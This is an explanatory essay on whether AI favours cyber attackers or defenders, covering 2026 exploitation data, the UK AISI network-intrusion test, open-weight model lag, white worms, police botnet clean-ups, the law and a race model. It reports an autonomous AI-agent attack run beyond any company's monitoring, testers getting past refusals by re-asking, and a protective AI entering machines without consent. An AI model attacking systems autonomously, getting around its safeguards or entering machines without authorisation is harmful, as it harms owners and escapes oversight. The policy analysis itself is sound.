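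Software also changes, and the changes bring new flaws. Suppose that defenders remove a tenth of a program's flaws each month and programmers add 100 new ones. A program with 1,000 flaws will stay at about 1,000. If AI lets defenders remove half of the flaws each month, the number falls towards 200. If AI doubles both the share that defenders remove and the number that programmers add, the program stays at about 1,000. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that defence wins decisively only if defenders can find a large majority of the flaws in their systems, and find them faster than new ones appear. New code gives defenders an advantage, because they can search it before attackers can get hold of it.

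Some of the model's other simplifications have little effect on the result, or make defenders look weaker than they are. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern when they assumed that flaws become harder to find as the search goes on. In the model, a single flaw is also enough for an attack to succeed, but many real attacks need several, so fixing one may be enough to stop them. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, used four zero-days in Windows.

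### Organisations that don't keep up

The model assumes that defenders respond when attackers try harder. Murphy and Stone argue that many organisations won't. What they call "trailing-edge organizations" run old software, have few security staff and are slow to install patches. The average balance between attack and defence is a poor guide to how these organisations will fare. If defenders in the example stay at 100 discoveries while attackers go from 10 to 99, the attackers' private stock grows from 9 to 89 and never shrinks.

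There are many such organisations. Murphy and Stone quote a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40% used two-factor authentication, which requires something besides a password. Some of these organisations are large. In March 2017 the credit agency Equifax learned of a serious flaw in the software behind its web applications and patched its systems within days, but it missed one old application. Attackers got in through that application in May and stole records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax took 76 days to notice. Auditors had told the company years earlier to automate its patching and keep a proper list of its machines, but it had done neither.

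Most careless companies have escaped attack because skilled criminals are scarce and have better targets. Murphy and Stone expect AI to end this protection. In a made-up example, breaking into a dental practice takes a criminal two weeks of work worth $5,000 and has a one in ten chance of bringing in a $20,000 ransom. The expected income is $2,000, so the criminal doesn't bother. If an AI no more skilled than the criminal can do the same job for $200, the attack becomes worthwhile, and so do attacks on thousands of similar practices. Murphy and Stone add that people without technical training will be able to launch attacks, and that investigators will lose many of the clues that now help them identify attackers.

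This is a plausible argument about incentives, but Murphy and Stone did not measure the effect. They also say too little about how criminals get paid. By their own account, the WannaCry worm caused more than $4 billion in losses in 2017 but earned its makers only about $250,000. The small amount of confirmed damage from PHP2Shell is another reason to be cautious about predicting an immediate wave of attacks. It is weak evidence about the longer run, because attackers had to adapt their exploits to each target, and AI makes that kind of work easier.

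### What attackers exploited in 2026

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) compared the flaws disclosed between January 2025 and August 2026 with those that attackers were seen exploiting. According to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Google saw attackers exploit 141 flaws in those eight months, equivalent to about 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

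Disclosures doubled between two months of 2026, while attacks grew by two thirds from the average month of 2025 to the average month of 2026, so the two growth rates are not directly comparable. The number of exploited flaws that Google rates as high-risk grew much faster, from 28 in 2025 to 75 in the first eight months of 2026.

The 0.23% is also less reassuring than it looks. IlSoftware.it's *L'AI sta raddoppiando le falle software scoperte* explains that automated numbering inflates the count of disclosures. About 5,000 entries in the study concern the Linux kernel, and Google saw no zero-day attacks through any of them. If the number of harmless entries doubles, the exploited share halves without anyone becoming safer. Attackers will also exploit some of the newest flaws later. Most importantly, the study counts flaws, not victims. One flaw can expose a single server or a million, so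 the study can't be used to test Murphy and Stone's prediction that attackers will go after many more organisations.

Google's researchers attribute most of the growth in exploitation to flaws that were already public. Zero-day exploitation rose only from an average of eight flaws a month in 2025 to 11 in 2026. The researchers think attackers may be using AI to turn patches and announcements into working exploits, which is the danger the model implies for unpatched machines. For example, an AI research agent discovered a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and one group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure. Five more groups followed within a week.

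It is less clear why zero-day attacks have grown so little. In ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing* (2026), Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam suggests that AI may not yet be good at finding important new flaws, or that attackers may be finding them and keeping quiet. Povolny favours the first explanation, but it fits badly with the thousands of serious flaws that defenders found with AI during the same months. Another possibility is that most attackers lacked the best models, which defenders had. The slow growth may not last. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports that the monthly count jumped to 22 in August, though one month is too little to establish a trend.

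VulnCheck's figures for the first half of 2026 are just as mixed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* says attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI, or 1.3%, about the same share as for other flaws. VulnCheck records more exploitation than Google does, so its percentage can't be compared with Google's. According to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026*, the number of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of publication held steady at roughly 200 while disclosures grew. But the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80.

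In November, Google described what it called the first attack it had observed in which an AI system discovered and exploited flaws without human help. Rediff's *Google Detects First AI-Led Autonomous Cyberattack* (2026) reports that Google found an unprotected server running a team of AI agents. The agents compared software before and after security patches to work out what had changed, then wrote exploits and ran them, apparently against French media, entertainment and education websites. Since the agents started from patches, the case is better evidence of fast attacks on flaws that already have a fix than of the discovery of new ones. The models ran on the attacker's own equipment, so no AI company could monitor them or cut them off.

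### The British test network

On 1 December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into Zero Energy, its simulated network for an invented company that does sensitive research. Earlier test networks contained a deliberately planted way in, but this one didn't. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* says that AISI spent five months on the network and expected no model released in 2026 to succeed.

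Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the test. The company's office, management and research networks each had its own login system. Administrators had to use a special workstation, internal traffic was signed or encrypted, and security software monitored the machines. The models started on a computer on the network but had no passwords. They had to obtain a scrambled copy of the research administrator's password, which would give them control of the research network's Windows machines.

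OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took a little over five hours and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

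The test was easier than a real attack in some important ways. OpenAI's usual safeguards were off. No person or AI responded to alarms, so the models didn't have to avoid detection, which is one of the main difficulties of a real intrusion. One of Windows' stronger protections was off for technical reasons. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the machines that faced the outside world. But the network also had none of the old, forgotten software that makes many real networks easy to enter. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it was possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

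AISI's test therefore shows a large jump in what attackers could do, but not how the balance between attackers and defenders has changed, because only the attacker had AI. The owner of a similar network could spend the same $168 to have the model attack it, have the model fix what it found, and repeat this until the attacks failed. A test of the balance would have one copy of the model harden the network before another attacked it. If the attacks still succeeded after a few thousand dollars' worth of hardening, that would count against the whole proposal.

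Results were less dramatic when Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested the model on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither solved any in the most difficult category.

### How long a head start lasts

If more searching by both sides helps attackers first, defenders would benefit from searching alone for a while. This is the reasoning behind restricted release, in which a company gives a powerful model to selected defenders before anyone else can use it. In the example with 1,000 flaws, if defenders go from 100 discoveries to 900 while attackers stay at ten, the attackers' private stock falls from nine to one without ever rising to 25. But if attackers then get the same tools and find 90 flaws, their private stock returns to nine. The head start does lasting good only if defenders find and fix nearly everything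 before it ends.

Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview in April 2026, through Project Glasswing. Its lead over other companies was short. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of AISI's expert-level security tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. Other large companies can also restrict or monitor their models, so defenders could still keep their advantage. Open-weight models are a bigger problem, because users can remove their safeguards.

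AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on short security tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it matched a model from November 2025. It was also cheaper, at an estimated $46 for a long attack compared with about $85. AISI's testers met few refusals, and when DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, they got around this by asking again.

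A lead of a few months matters more when models improve quickly. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports AISI's estimate that the length of security tasks models can reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, defenders with a lead of four to seven months have models that can handle tasks about two to three times as long as attackers' models can. Newer models have improved even faster, so the same lead may now give defenders a larger advantage. AISI also cautions that open-weight models may not match the latest jumps on the same schedule. The NCSC nevertheless expects open-weight models as capable as the Astra models to appear during 2027.

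Defenders have not used the time well enough. Seven months after Glasswing began, at the long end of AISI's estimate, most of the flaws Anthropic had reported still had no known patch, though many of the reports were recent. A few months is plenty for a hosting company that updates its customers' sites in two days, but a factory that stops its production line once a year needs much longer.

Safeguards on public models can extend defenders' head start a little. OpenAI says Astra refuses 91.5% of forbidden requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with attacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also applies stricter rules to accounts that look risky, which should make repeated attempts harder. These safeguards don't affect someone running an open-weight model.

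Better models may also eventually stop helping. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that leading developers can often use their stronger models to defend against weaker ones, but that this advantage disappears as a field approaches the limit of possible performance. The outcome then depends on whether the capability itself favours attack or defence. For finding flaws in a fixed program, the 2019 model suggests that the limit favours defence, since defenders can find and fix every flaw. Writing for Google's cloud business, deSouza (2026) makes a similar forecast in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, predicting that code will end up harder to exploit than ever, but only after a dangerous transition. Google has a commercial interest in this forecast because it sells protection for that transition,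 but the forecast agrees with the theory.

Restricting access also keeps out people who could help. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) recounts the legal scholar Swire's argument that openness about software usually helps defenders more than hackers, because flaws are hard to keep secret and programmers can fix the ones they know about. Governments and AI companies faced a similar choice over encryption. In December 2026, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their AI research on breaking it. The companies restricted access to their findings but announced no pause. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure and against slowing the research.

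Organisations that get early access, as Glasswing's partners did, tend to be good at security already. A small hospital or a town council benefits only if its suppliers find the flaws and it installs their patches. If it doesn't install them, attackers can use the partners' published fixes as a list of ways in, and it has no model of its own to check whether anyone has done so. After the Zero Energy test, the NCSC advised patching within hours and replacing or disconnecting any internet-facing system that its owner can't scan, patch or monitor, but people won't do this for a router they have forgotten about.

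## What happened when defenders entered machines without asking, and what does the law allow?

Since at least 2003, people have broken into other people's computers to secure them. Most private attempts caused damage or made repairs that were lost when the machine restarted. Police operations have apparently done much less harm, but they dealt with machines that criminals or spies already controlled, and mostly left the underlying flaws for the owners to fix. In most countries, a private person or company that enters a machine without permission commits a crime, even if they do it to repair the machine.

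### Welchia

In August 2003 the Blaster worm infected more than 100,000 Windows computers within a week, using a flaw that Microsoft had patched almost a month earlier. A week after Blaster appeared, somebody released a second worm, Welchia or Nachi, which got in through the same flaw and removed Blaster. The Chinese University of Hong Kong's *MSBLAST.D (W32/Nachi) Worm* describes how Welchia then installed Microsoft's patch and restarted the computer to activate it. This repair survived later restarts, which few white worms have managed since.

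But Welchia damaged the machines it entered. Redmond Channel Partner's *White Hat Worm Tries to Remove Blaster* (2003) reports that the worm crashed a service on Windows 2000 computers and made every machine less secure by leaving a file-transfer server on it.

Welchia's search for new machines did even more harm. Before attacking an address, it sent a ping, a short message that checks whether a machine is there, and the infected computers together sent enough pings to overwhelm whole networks. According to Smarter MSP, this shut down the US Navy's unclassified network, which Blaster had not infected. It also disrupted visa processing at the State Department and forced Air Canada to check in passengers by hand. Rowe (2003), an administrator at Oakland University, wrote that the pings had effectively stopped all traffic there, though a power cut had added to the trouble.

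Nobody has a reliable count of the machines Welchia infected. In *Nachi/Welchia Aftermath*, the network operator Van Dussen (2004) estimated that people had cleaned only 20 to 30% of them by the end of 2003, and was unsure whether the rest numbered thousands or millions. Welchia's author had programmed it to delete itself from 1 January 2004, and network traffic returned to normal only after that. Blaster lasted longer, and a year after the outbreak researchers still saw up to 4,100 addresses a day trying to spread it.

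### Worms that guarded routers and cameras

Later white worms targeted small devices. In 2014 a researcher found an unfamiliar program, Linux.Wifatch, on his home router. The security company Symantec (2015) estimated that it had spread to tens of thousands of devices. It got in mostly by trying weak or factory-set passwords on Telnet, an old service for typing commands to a device remotely. Wifatch removed other malware, shut Telnet down and left a message in its place telling the owner to change the password and update the firmware. Resetting the device removed Wifatch, but the device could then be infected again.

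Symantec watched Wifatch for months and saw no malicious use, but found back doors through which its makers could send any command signed with their secret key. The makers, who called themselves the White Team, published the program's source code, SecurityWeek reported. Asked whether owners should trust them, they answered, "Of course not, you should secure your device." They pointed out that somebody could steal the key or find a bug that let others in.

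The Hajime worm appeared in October 2016, soon after the code of Mirai became public. Criminals had used Mirai to capture cameras and routers and combine them into a botnet, a network that one operator controls. They then flooded targets with traffic. One target was Dyn, a company that large websites relied on to be reachable. Hajime broke into devices by trying the same passwords as Mirai. On each device, it blocked four entry points that such malware often used and displayed a message from its author, who claimed to be a "white hat", or well-meaning hacker. Symantec explains that the device held these changes only in working memory, so after a restart it was as vulnerable as before and another worm could capture it.

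Estimates of Hajime's size vary. Rapidity Networks, which discovered it, estimated that 130,000 to 185,000 devices were infected, according to SecurityWeek's *White Hat Hacker Created Mysterious IoT Worm, Symantec Says*, while Symantec's cautious estimate was in the tens of thousands. The best measurements are in *Measurement and Analysis of Hajime, a Peer-to-peer IoT Botnet*, for which Herwig, Harvey and colleagues contacted the infected devices directly over several months. They found up to about 95,000 active at once. They also collected more than 10.5 million of the keys that identify infected devices, but this figure counts many devices repeatedly because Hajime creates a new key each time it infects a device.

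The typical device stayed in Hajime's network for only about five hours. Herwig and colleagues attribute this to frequent restarts followed by new infections. A white worm that can't make lasting repairs therefore has to keep breaking in, and its author has to keep control of the network for as long as the devices need protection. In March 2018 Hajime's author added an exploit for MikroTik routers, taken from leaked CIA tools, and the number of active devices doubled almost immediately. Herwig and colleagues never saw Hajime attack anyone, but its author could have sent new instructions to all of these devices at any time.

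### BrickerBot

Janit0r, who wrote BrickerBot under that pseudonym, wanted to keep insecure devices out of criminals' hands even if that meant destroying them. In Help Net Security's *BrickerBot bricked 2 million IoT devices, its author claims*, Janit0r explained that the program first tried to secure a device without damaging it and, if this failed, turned to "plan B", which was to disable the device by overwriting its storage. Many devices could then no longer start properly. Slashdot's *BrickerBot Dev Claims Cyber-Attack That Affected Over 60,000 Indian Modems* says most could recover, but Silicon UK notes that in some cases even a factory reset didn't help.

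Janit0r claimed to have disabled 200,000 devices by January 2017, two million by late April and ten million by December. Nobody has confirmed these figures. *BrickerBot*, a report by the security company F5, mentions a lull in attacks on small devices during 2017 that would fit the claim, but F5 lacked the data to establish the cause. F5 also calls ten million devices barely a blip among the 8.4 billion then in use, which is an unfair comparison because most of the 8.4 billion were not open to Mirai. If the ten million figure is right, BrickerBot disabled about a hundred times as many devices as Hajime ever had active at once.

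Tripwire reports that Mirai and BrickerBot apparently competed for the same routers at Sierra Tel, an American internet provider. Customers had to carry their broken routers to the company's offices, replacements ran out, and repairs took almost two weeks. Bose's *Was It "BrickerBot"?* describes attacks in India in July 2017 that affected about 60,000 modems of one provider and 10,000 customers of another. Janit0r claimed responsibility, but Bose leaves open who did it. F5 notes that the owner of a destroyed device may buy another that is just as insecure.

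### A white worm that tells the owner

In *AntibIoTic*, De Donno, Dragoni and colleagues (2017) tried to design a better white worm on paper, borrowing much of Mirai's structure. The worm enters a vulnerable device, removes other malware and notifies the owner. If the owner doesn't fix the problem, the worm changes the administrator's password or updates the firmware. It leaves once the device is safe. The worm tries to install itself so that it survives a restart. If it can't, a central server detects the restart and sends it back in.

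The owner therefore gets a say only in the repair, after the break-in has happened. De Donno and colleagues concede that the break-in is illegal in several countries. They hope that publishing the code and letting a community improve it would earn people's trust. The 2017 paper only describes a design, so it includes no count of machines or record of harm. The most doubtful part is the firmware update. Symantec considers such updates extremely difficult on a large scale, because each device needs its own procedure and some need a person physically present. An AI agent that can read manuals and adapt to each model might handle the different procedures, but it couldn't perform physical steps such as pressing a button on a router.

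Waiting for the owner also gives other worms time to spread. In *Ethics in rotten apples*, Bonacina, Echegoyen and colleagues (2023) simulated a white worm that lies dormant while it prompts the owner to update. When owners responded slowly, a malicious worm could take over nearly the whole network before the repairs took effect. They conclude that a white worm can't wait long for owners to act and still prevent a large botnet. In one of their simulated networks, more than 20% of devices stayed in the botnet even when the white worm forced updates quickly. That figure does not predict how real routers would fare, because the simulation assumes that both worms use the same flaw and spread equally fast.

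### Schneier's objections

In *Benevolent Worms* (2008), Schneier repeated an argument he had been making since 2000. Good software distribution lets people choose the options they want, adapts the installation to the machine, makes the software easy to stop or uninstall, and keeps track of what is installed where. A worm spreads best if it is small, unobtrusive and hard to stop. Anything that makes a worm better at delivering software therefore makes it worse at spreading, even if its creator means well.

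Better engineering could address much of this. An AI could tailor the repair to the machine's exact model and software version, test it on an identical device first, and leave alone any machine it didn't recognise. But it would still miss things that only the owner knows. One of Schneier's readers deliberately kept an old iMac on an outdated operating system to copy the behaviour of an old program. An update would have made the machine useless for that purpose without causing any technical fault.

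Undoing a repair is also partly an engineering problem. The defender can save the old settings and leave instructions for restoring them. This would help the reader with the iMac, but not a clinic that had to turn patients away while its computers were down.

A defender can stop and keep records most easily without a worm. Welchia had an expiry date, but nobody could stop it during the four and a half months before that date. An operator that enters machines one at a time from its own servers can keep a list of them and stop as soon as something breaks. It can also limit its traffic, so it could have avoided the flood of pings. This method is somewhat slower than a worm, which may matter against a fast-spreading attacker.

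However well a patching worm is engineered, it still runs without the owner's consent, and Schneier regards that as wrong even when the patch works. In the comments under his post, the software entrepreneur Brad Templeton suggested a worm that only warns owners and tells them where to get the patch. This would avoid most of the practical dangers, but the worm would still break in, and many people would never see the warning. Wifatch left its message on Telnet, where only owners who tried to log in that way would see it. Another commenter proposed a program that stays on its owner's machine until another machine attacks it, then enters the attacking machine to remove the worm. This would limit break-ins to machines that are already harming others, and police forces have since done something close to it.

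### What the police have done

The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Court-Authorized Effort to Disrupt Exploitation of Microsoft Exchange Server* (2021) reports that in early 2021 several hacking groups broke into company mail servers running Microsoft Exchange and installed web shells, small scripts that let them return and run commands. Many owners removed the scripts, but hundreds remained at the end of March. After copying the scripts, the FBI sent each server a command in April, through the web shell, to delete only that script. PubKGroup calls this the first known operation of its kind.

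The operations since then include the following.

| Operation | Machines cleaned or changed | What investigators did | What they left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange, 2021 | Hundreds of US servers | Deleted one group's web shells | The flaws and any other malware |
| Emotet, 2021 | Computers in many countries, out of about 1.6 million infected | Cut Emotet off from its operators, then removed it | Other malware that Emotet had installed |
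| PlugX, 2024–25 | About 4,258 US computers and networks, and others abroad | Deleted PlugX | Any weakness that could let it return |
| Masquerade, 2026 | Routers in more than 23 US states | Reset hijacked settings and blocked the intruders' way in | Outdated firmware |
| SocGholish, 2026 | 14,971 WordPress sites | Removed malicious code | Updates and passwords, for which owners remain responsible |
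| Gootloader, 2026 | More than 100 servers | Removed malware and seized domain names | Infected computers that victims still had to clean |

Emotet was a program that criminals used to get into computers and install other malware, often for a fee. In January 2021 police forces from eight countries took over its servers. German police prepared a replacement file, which infected machines downloaded as if it were a regular Emotet update. The file cut the machines off from the criminals, then removed Emotet on 25 April. The delay gave owners and investigators three months to look for other malware, which the file didn't remove. The FBI also gave 4.3 million email addresses that Emotet's operators had collected to Have I Been Pwned, a website where people can check whether criminals have their data.

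The PlugX operation used a similar weakness in the criminals' own system. PlugX let hackers working for the Chinese government control Windows computers. In September 2023 the French company Sekoia found the server that sent PlugX its commands, and by July 2024 French police controlled it, according to Courthouse News. PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself. According to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*, the FBI tested the command and found that it neither interfered with the computers' normal functions nor collected their contents. The FBI then obtained nine successive warrants to use it on US computers, and the last expired on 3 January 2025.

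Operation Masquerade, which the FBI announced in April 2026, came closest to a defensive takeover. Russian military intelligence had used known flaws to steal the passwords of TP-Link routers and change their settings, so that requests for certain websites led to fake copies that collected passwords and emails. According to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of DNS Hijacking Network*, the FBI sent the routers commands that collected evidence, restored the settings and blocked the intruders' original way in. Investigators had tested the commands extensively on the affected hardware and firmware, and owners could undo the changes with the reset button.

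iTnews' *FBI remotely patched privately-owned routers to evict Russian GRU spies* says the FBI "patched" thousands of routers. This is misleading, since the FBI changed settings and then urged owners to install new firmware themselves. The number is doubtful too. The Justice Department's "thousands" refers to routers with stolen passwords worldwide, and MeriTalk notes that officials gave no figure for the routers they targeted. In January 2024 the FBI had carried out a similar operation on hundreds of home and office routers, as the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of Botnet* (2024) reports.

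In June 2026 police from the Netherlands, Canada, the United States and Germany acted against SocGholish, malware that criminals had hidden in legitimate websites. The Shadowserver Foundation (2026), a non-profit that took part, counts 14,971 cleaned sites. Help Net Security's *Law enforcement hits SocGholish* (2026) reports that owners received notices and help securing their sites, which is more than most operations provide.

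The US Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) announced the Gootloader clean-up on 12 November. The authorities removed the malware from just over 100 servers and left it to Shadowserver, internet providers and security teams to identify other infected systems and help clean them. The figure in the headline of dpa-AFX's *Gootloader Malware That Infected Over 25000 Systems Worldwide Dismantled* (2026) includes all the computers infected since 2018, rather than only those cleaned.

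Police can also disable a botnet without changing the infected machines. The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026) describes an operation in August against Sality, which had controlled up to a million machines. Investigators redirected the machines' traffic away from the criminals. This avoids the risk of breaking anybody's computer, but it doesn't remove the malware or prevent other intruders from breaking in.

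### How the owners found out

Owners usually learn of such an operation only afterwards. TechTarget's *FBI removes web shells from infected Exchange servers* reports that in 2021 the FBI acted without telling the servers' owners or getting their consent. It then used an official FBI account to email owners whose addresses were public, and asked internet providers to notify the rest. In the PlugX and Masquerade operations, it relied on internet providers to notify owners. TechTarget's *FBI removes Chinese PlugX malware from 4,258 U.S. computers* explains that the FBI gave no advance warning about PlugX because the hackers might have found out and changed their methods.

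That is a good reason for secrecy before the operation. Afterwards, notifying the owner sometimes matters more than the FBI's own repair, because only the owner can close the flaw or search for other intruders. But people may well mistake an unexpected email about a hacked server for a scam, and owners who had already ignored Microsoft's warnings are the least likely to act on it.

### What the law permits

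In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it, or to deliberately damage one by sending it code. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is similar. The Budapest Convention, an international treaty on cybercrime, requires its roughly 80 member countries to have laws of this kind. These laws generally have no exception for people who break in to help. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, which can include correcting a flaw, if the researcher takes care to avoid harm. Welchia's author would probably not have met that condition. The policy is also only guidance for federal prosecutors, so it would not stop a state prosecutor from charging the operator of a white worm, or a computer's owner from suing.

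The police need a warrant. American judges could once approve searches only in their own districts, with few exceptions, which was impractical for a botnet spread across the country. Since December 2016, Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure has let one judge authorise remote searches of many computers if hackers have damaged machines in five or more districts. Investigators may then copy or seize data on those computers, and must make reasonable efforts to notify the owners. Deleting a web shell fits this rule fairly well, since the FBI can treat the script as evidence to copy and remove. Blocking an intruder's way into a router goes further, but the court authorised that too in Masquerade.

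The word "damaged" in the rule limits the stronger version of the proposal, because it covers only computers that hackers have already interfered with. If the hypothetical home router is vulnerable but nobody has broken into it, this provision does not allow the FBI to enter it and install a patch. A government that wanted AI to secure such routers would need a new law, and in the United States the courts would have to decide whether the programme respected the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches.

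Japan has gone further than most democracies. Since 2019 it has let a government institute try weak passwords on internet-connected devices across the country. When a password works, the institute changes nothing on the device and has the internet provider tell the owner. In May 2025 parliament passed an active cyber defence law, which lets the police enter and disable computers used in serious attacks. The armed forces can do the same when an attack is especially sophisticated and appears to come from a foreign state. An independent commission must normally approve each operation beforehand. The government set 1 October 2026 as the start date for these powers, and the whole system is due to be in place in 2027. The law allows action before an attack does damage, but it is aimed at machines that attackers use and gives no general permission to repair neglected ones.

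Members of the US Congress introduced the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act in 2017 and again in 2019, but it never became law. It would have allowed the victim of an attack, after notifying the FBI, to go outside its own network to identify the attacker or disrupt the attack. Critics feared that companies would hit the wrong target, since attackers usually work through machines they have hijacked from other people. Even if the bill had passed, it would not have allowed defenders to take over a vulnerable router, because the router's owner has attacked nobody. Companies can lawfully fight botnets through the courts, and Microsoft has repeatedly obtained civil orders to take over the internet addresses from which criminals control infected machines.

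### Machines in another country

An American warrant gives the FBI no authority over a computer in Brazil. The police have dealt with this by making each country responsible for the machines within its borders. In the PlugX operation, French police controlled the server, but the FBI still got American warrants before deleting anything in the United States. Sekoia had proposed letting each country decide whether to have its machines cleaned. This respects national law, but computers in countries that refuse or don't answer remain infected.

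States disagree about whether entering a computer abroad is illegal in itself. France holds that it can violate a country's sovereignty, while Britain has argued that international law has no such rule specific to cyberspace. Japan's law requires the authorities to consult the foreign minister before acting against a server abroad. That procedure suits a few carefully chosen targets, but it's hard to see how it could work for millions of routers.

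A worm would spread across borders. Symantec found large concentrations of Hajime infections in Brazil and Iran. If Hajime had been an American government programme, Iran could not have known whether the Americans had secured its routers or prepared them for an attack, because the break-in looks the same either way. A state might reasonably respond as if it had been attacked. International agreements could reduce this danger, but states are least likely to sign them with the states they distrust most.

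### Is it right to act without consent?

The best argument for acting without consent is that vulnerable machines endanger other people. According to Herwig and colleagues, the Mirai attack on Dyn reached 1.2 terabits per second, all from devices whose owners probably knew nothing about it. One of Schneier's readers argued that nobody has a right to run an infected server on a public network, just as nobody may start a fire and then keep the fire brigade away. Wifatch used other people's devices without asking, but it also stopped password thefts, saved electricity and kept devices from overheating, and the White Team believed these benefits outweighed the intrusion. The team agreed, though, that a truly ethical program would ask first.

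The comparison with a fire fits a machine that is already attacking others. A machine that is only vulnerable is more like a pile of old tyres in a front yard, another of that reader's examples. The authorities can remove the tyres, but only after several warnings and a court case. The reader thought this was too much process for millions of small cases, so favoured patching without consent. Disconnecting the machines would be less intrusive, but it would punish people whose only fault was not understanding their router.

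The evidence is against another reader's argument that a white worm can do no harm overall because it enters only machines that a malicious worm would otherwise have taken. Millions of servers stayed vulnerable to PHP2Shell in 2026, but few break-ins were confirmed. Welchia harmed the Navy's network, which had not had Blaster.

Suppose that defenders enter a million vulnerable routers, a tenth of which attackers would otherwise have captured, and accidentally break one in a thousand. They prevent 100,000 captures and break 1,000 routers, but if the breakages are random, attackers would never have captured about 900 of those 1,000. The overall result looks excellent, but each of the 900 owners can object that somebody broke a working router to protect strangers. Counting routers also understates their complaint, because a captured router often keeps working for its owner, while a broken one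 may cut off a household's telephone.

De Donno and colleagues suggest that owners might welcome a white worm, because some laws could hold them responsible for attacks from their devices. This would persuade few owners, as most have never heard of such a liability. It is more plausible that many would agree to a free repair if asked. But defenders can't know which owners would have refused, and the refusals may come from those with the most to lose, such as a hospital whose scanner works only with its certified software. F5 rejects all of these justifications and adds that vigilantes undermine the work of researchers who stay within the law.

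Consent matters least when a machine is already harming others, the owner can't be reached in time, and the defender can make a small, tested change that the owner can reverse. Operation Masquerade met most of these conditions. The case for entering a machine that is only vulnerable is much weaker, because there is usually time to warn the owner and ask the internet provider to filter the traffic. It becomes stronger if a worm is already spreading through the flaw, as Blaster was, because a warning may arrive too late. In either case, the people responsible should be identifiable and answerable to a court, which rules out anonymous authors like Janit0r. They should also pay for what they break. A state that repaired routers at public expense could charge the manufacturers, who would otherwise have even less reason to sell secure ones.

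## Could a protective AI reach weak machines before a hostile one?

A protective AI could probably be first to reach machines that anyone can access over the internet, but only if it starts well before the hostile one or works clearly faster. If the hostile AI already has a hundred copies running when the first protective copy starts, the protective AI has to be about three times as fast to limit the hostile one to 1% of a million machines. Private networks are harder to protect, because an intruder already inside can reach machines that a protective AI outside cannot.

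### A race for a million machines

Suppose a flaw leaves *N* machines open to attack. At any moment, hostile copies hold *B* of them, protective copies have secured *W*, and the remaining *V* = *N* − *B* − *W* are still vulnerable. In the simplest model, every copy tries machines at random, and each machine stays for good with whichever side gets there first. The two sides then grow as follows:

d*B*/d*t* = *bBV* and d*W*/d*t* = *wWV*

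Each left-hand side is the number of machines that one AI gains per unit of time *t*. The speed *b* is the rate at which one hostile copy captures any particular vulnerable machine, and *w* is the same rate for a protective copy. An AI gains machines faster when it has more copies, and both AIs slow down as *V* shrinks, because more of their attempts hit machines that one of them already holds.

Dividing the first equation by *bB* and the second by *wW* leaves *V* on the right of both. The logarithms of *B* and *W* therefore always grow in the ratio of *b* to *w*. If the sides start with *B*₀ and *W*₀ copies, it follows that

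(*B*/*B*₀)^(1/*b*) = (*W*/*W*₀)^(1/*w*)

The race ends when no vulnerable machines remain, so that *B* + *W* = *N*. For a million machines, this gives the following results.

| Hostile copies at the start | Protective copies at the start | Protector's speed compared with the hostile side's | Hostile share at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | the same | 1% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 times | 1% |
| 1 | 1 | half | 99.9% |
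| 100 | 1 | the same | 99% |
| 100 | 1 | 1.5 times | 57% |
| 100 | 1 | 3 times | 1% |

A hundredfold head start alone helps the protector about as much as being 1.5 times as fast. But when the hostile side has that head start and the protector is 1.5 times as fast, the two advantages don't quite cancel out, and the hostile side keeps 57% of the machines.

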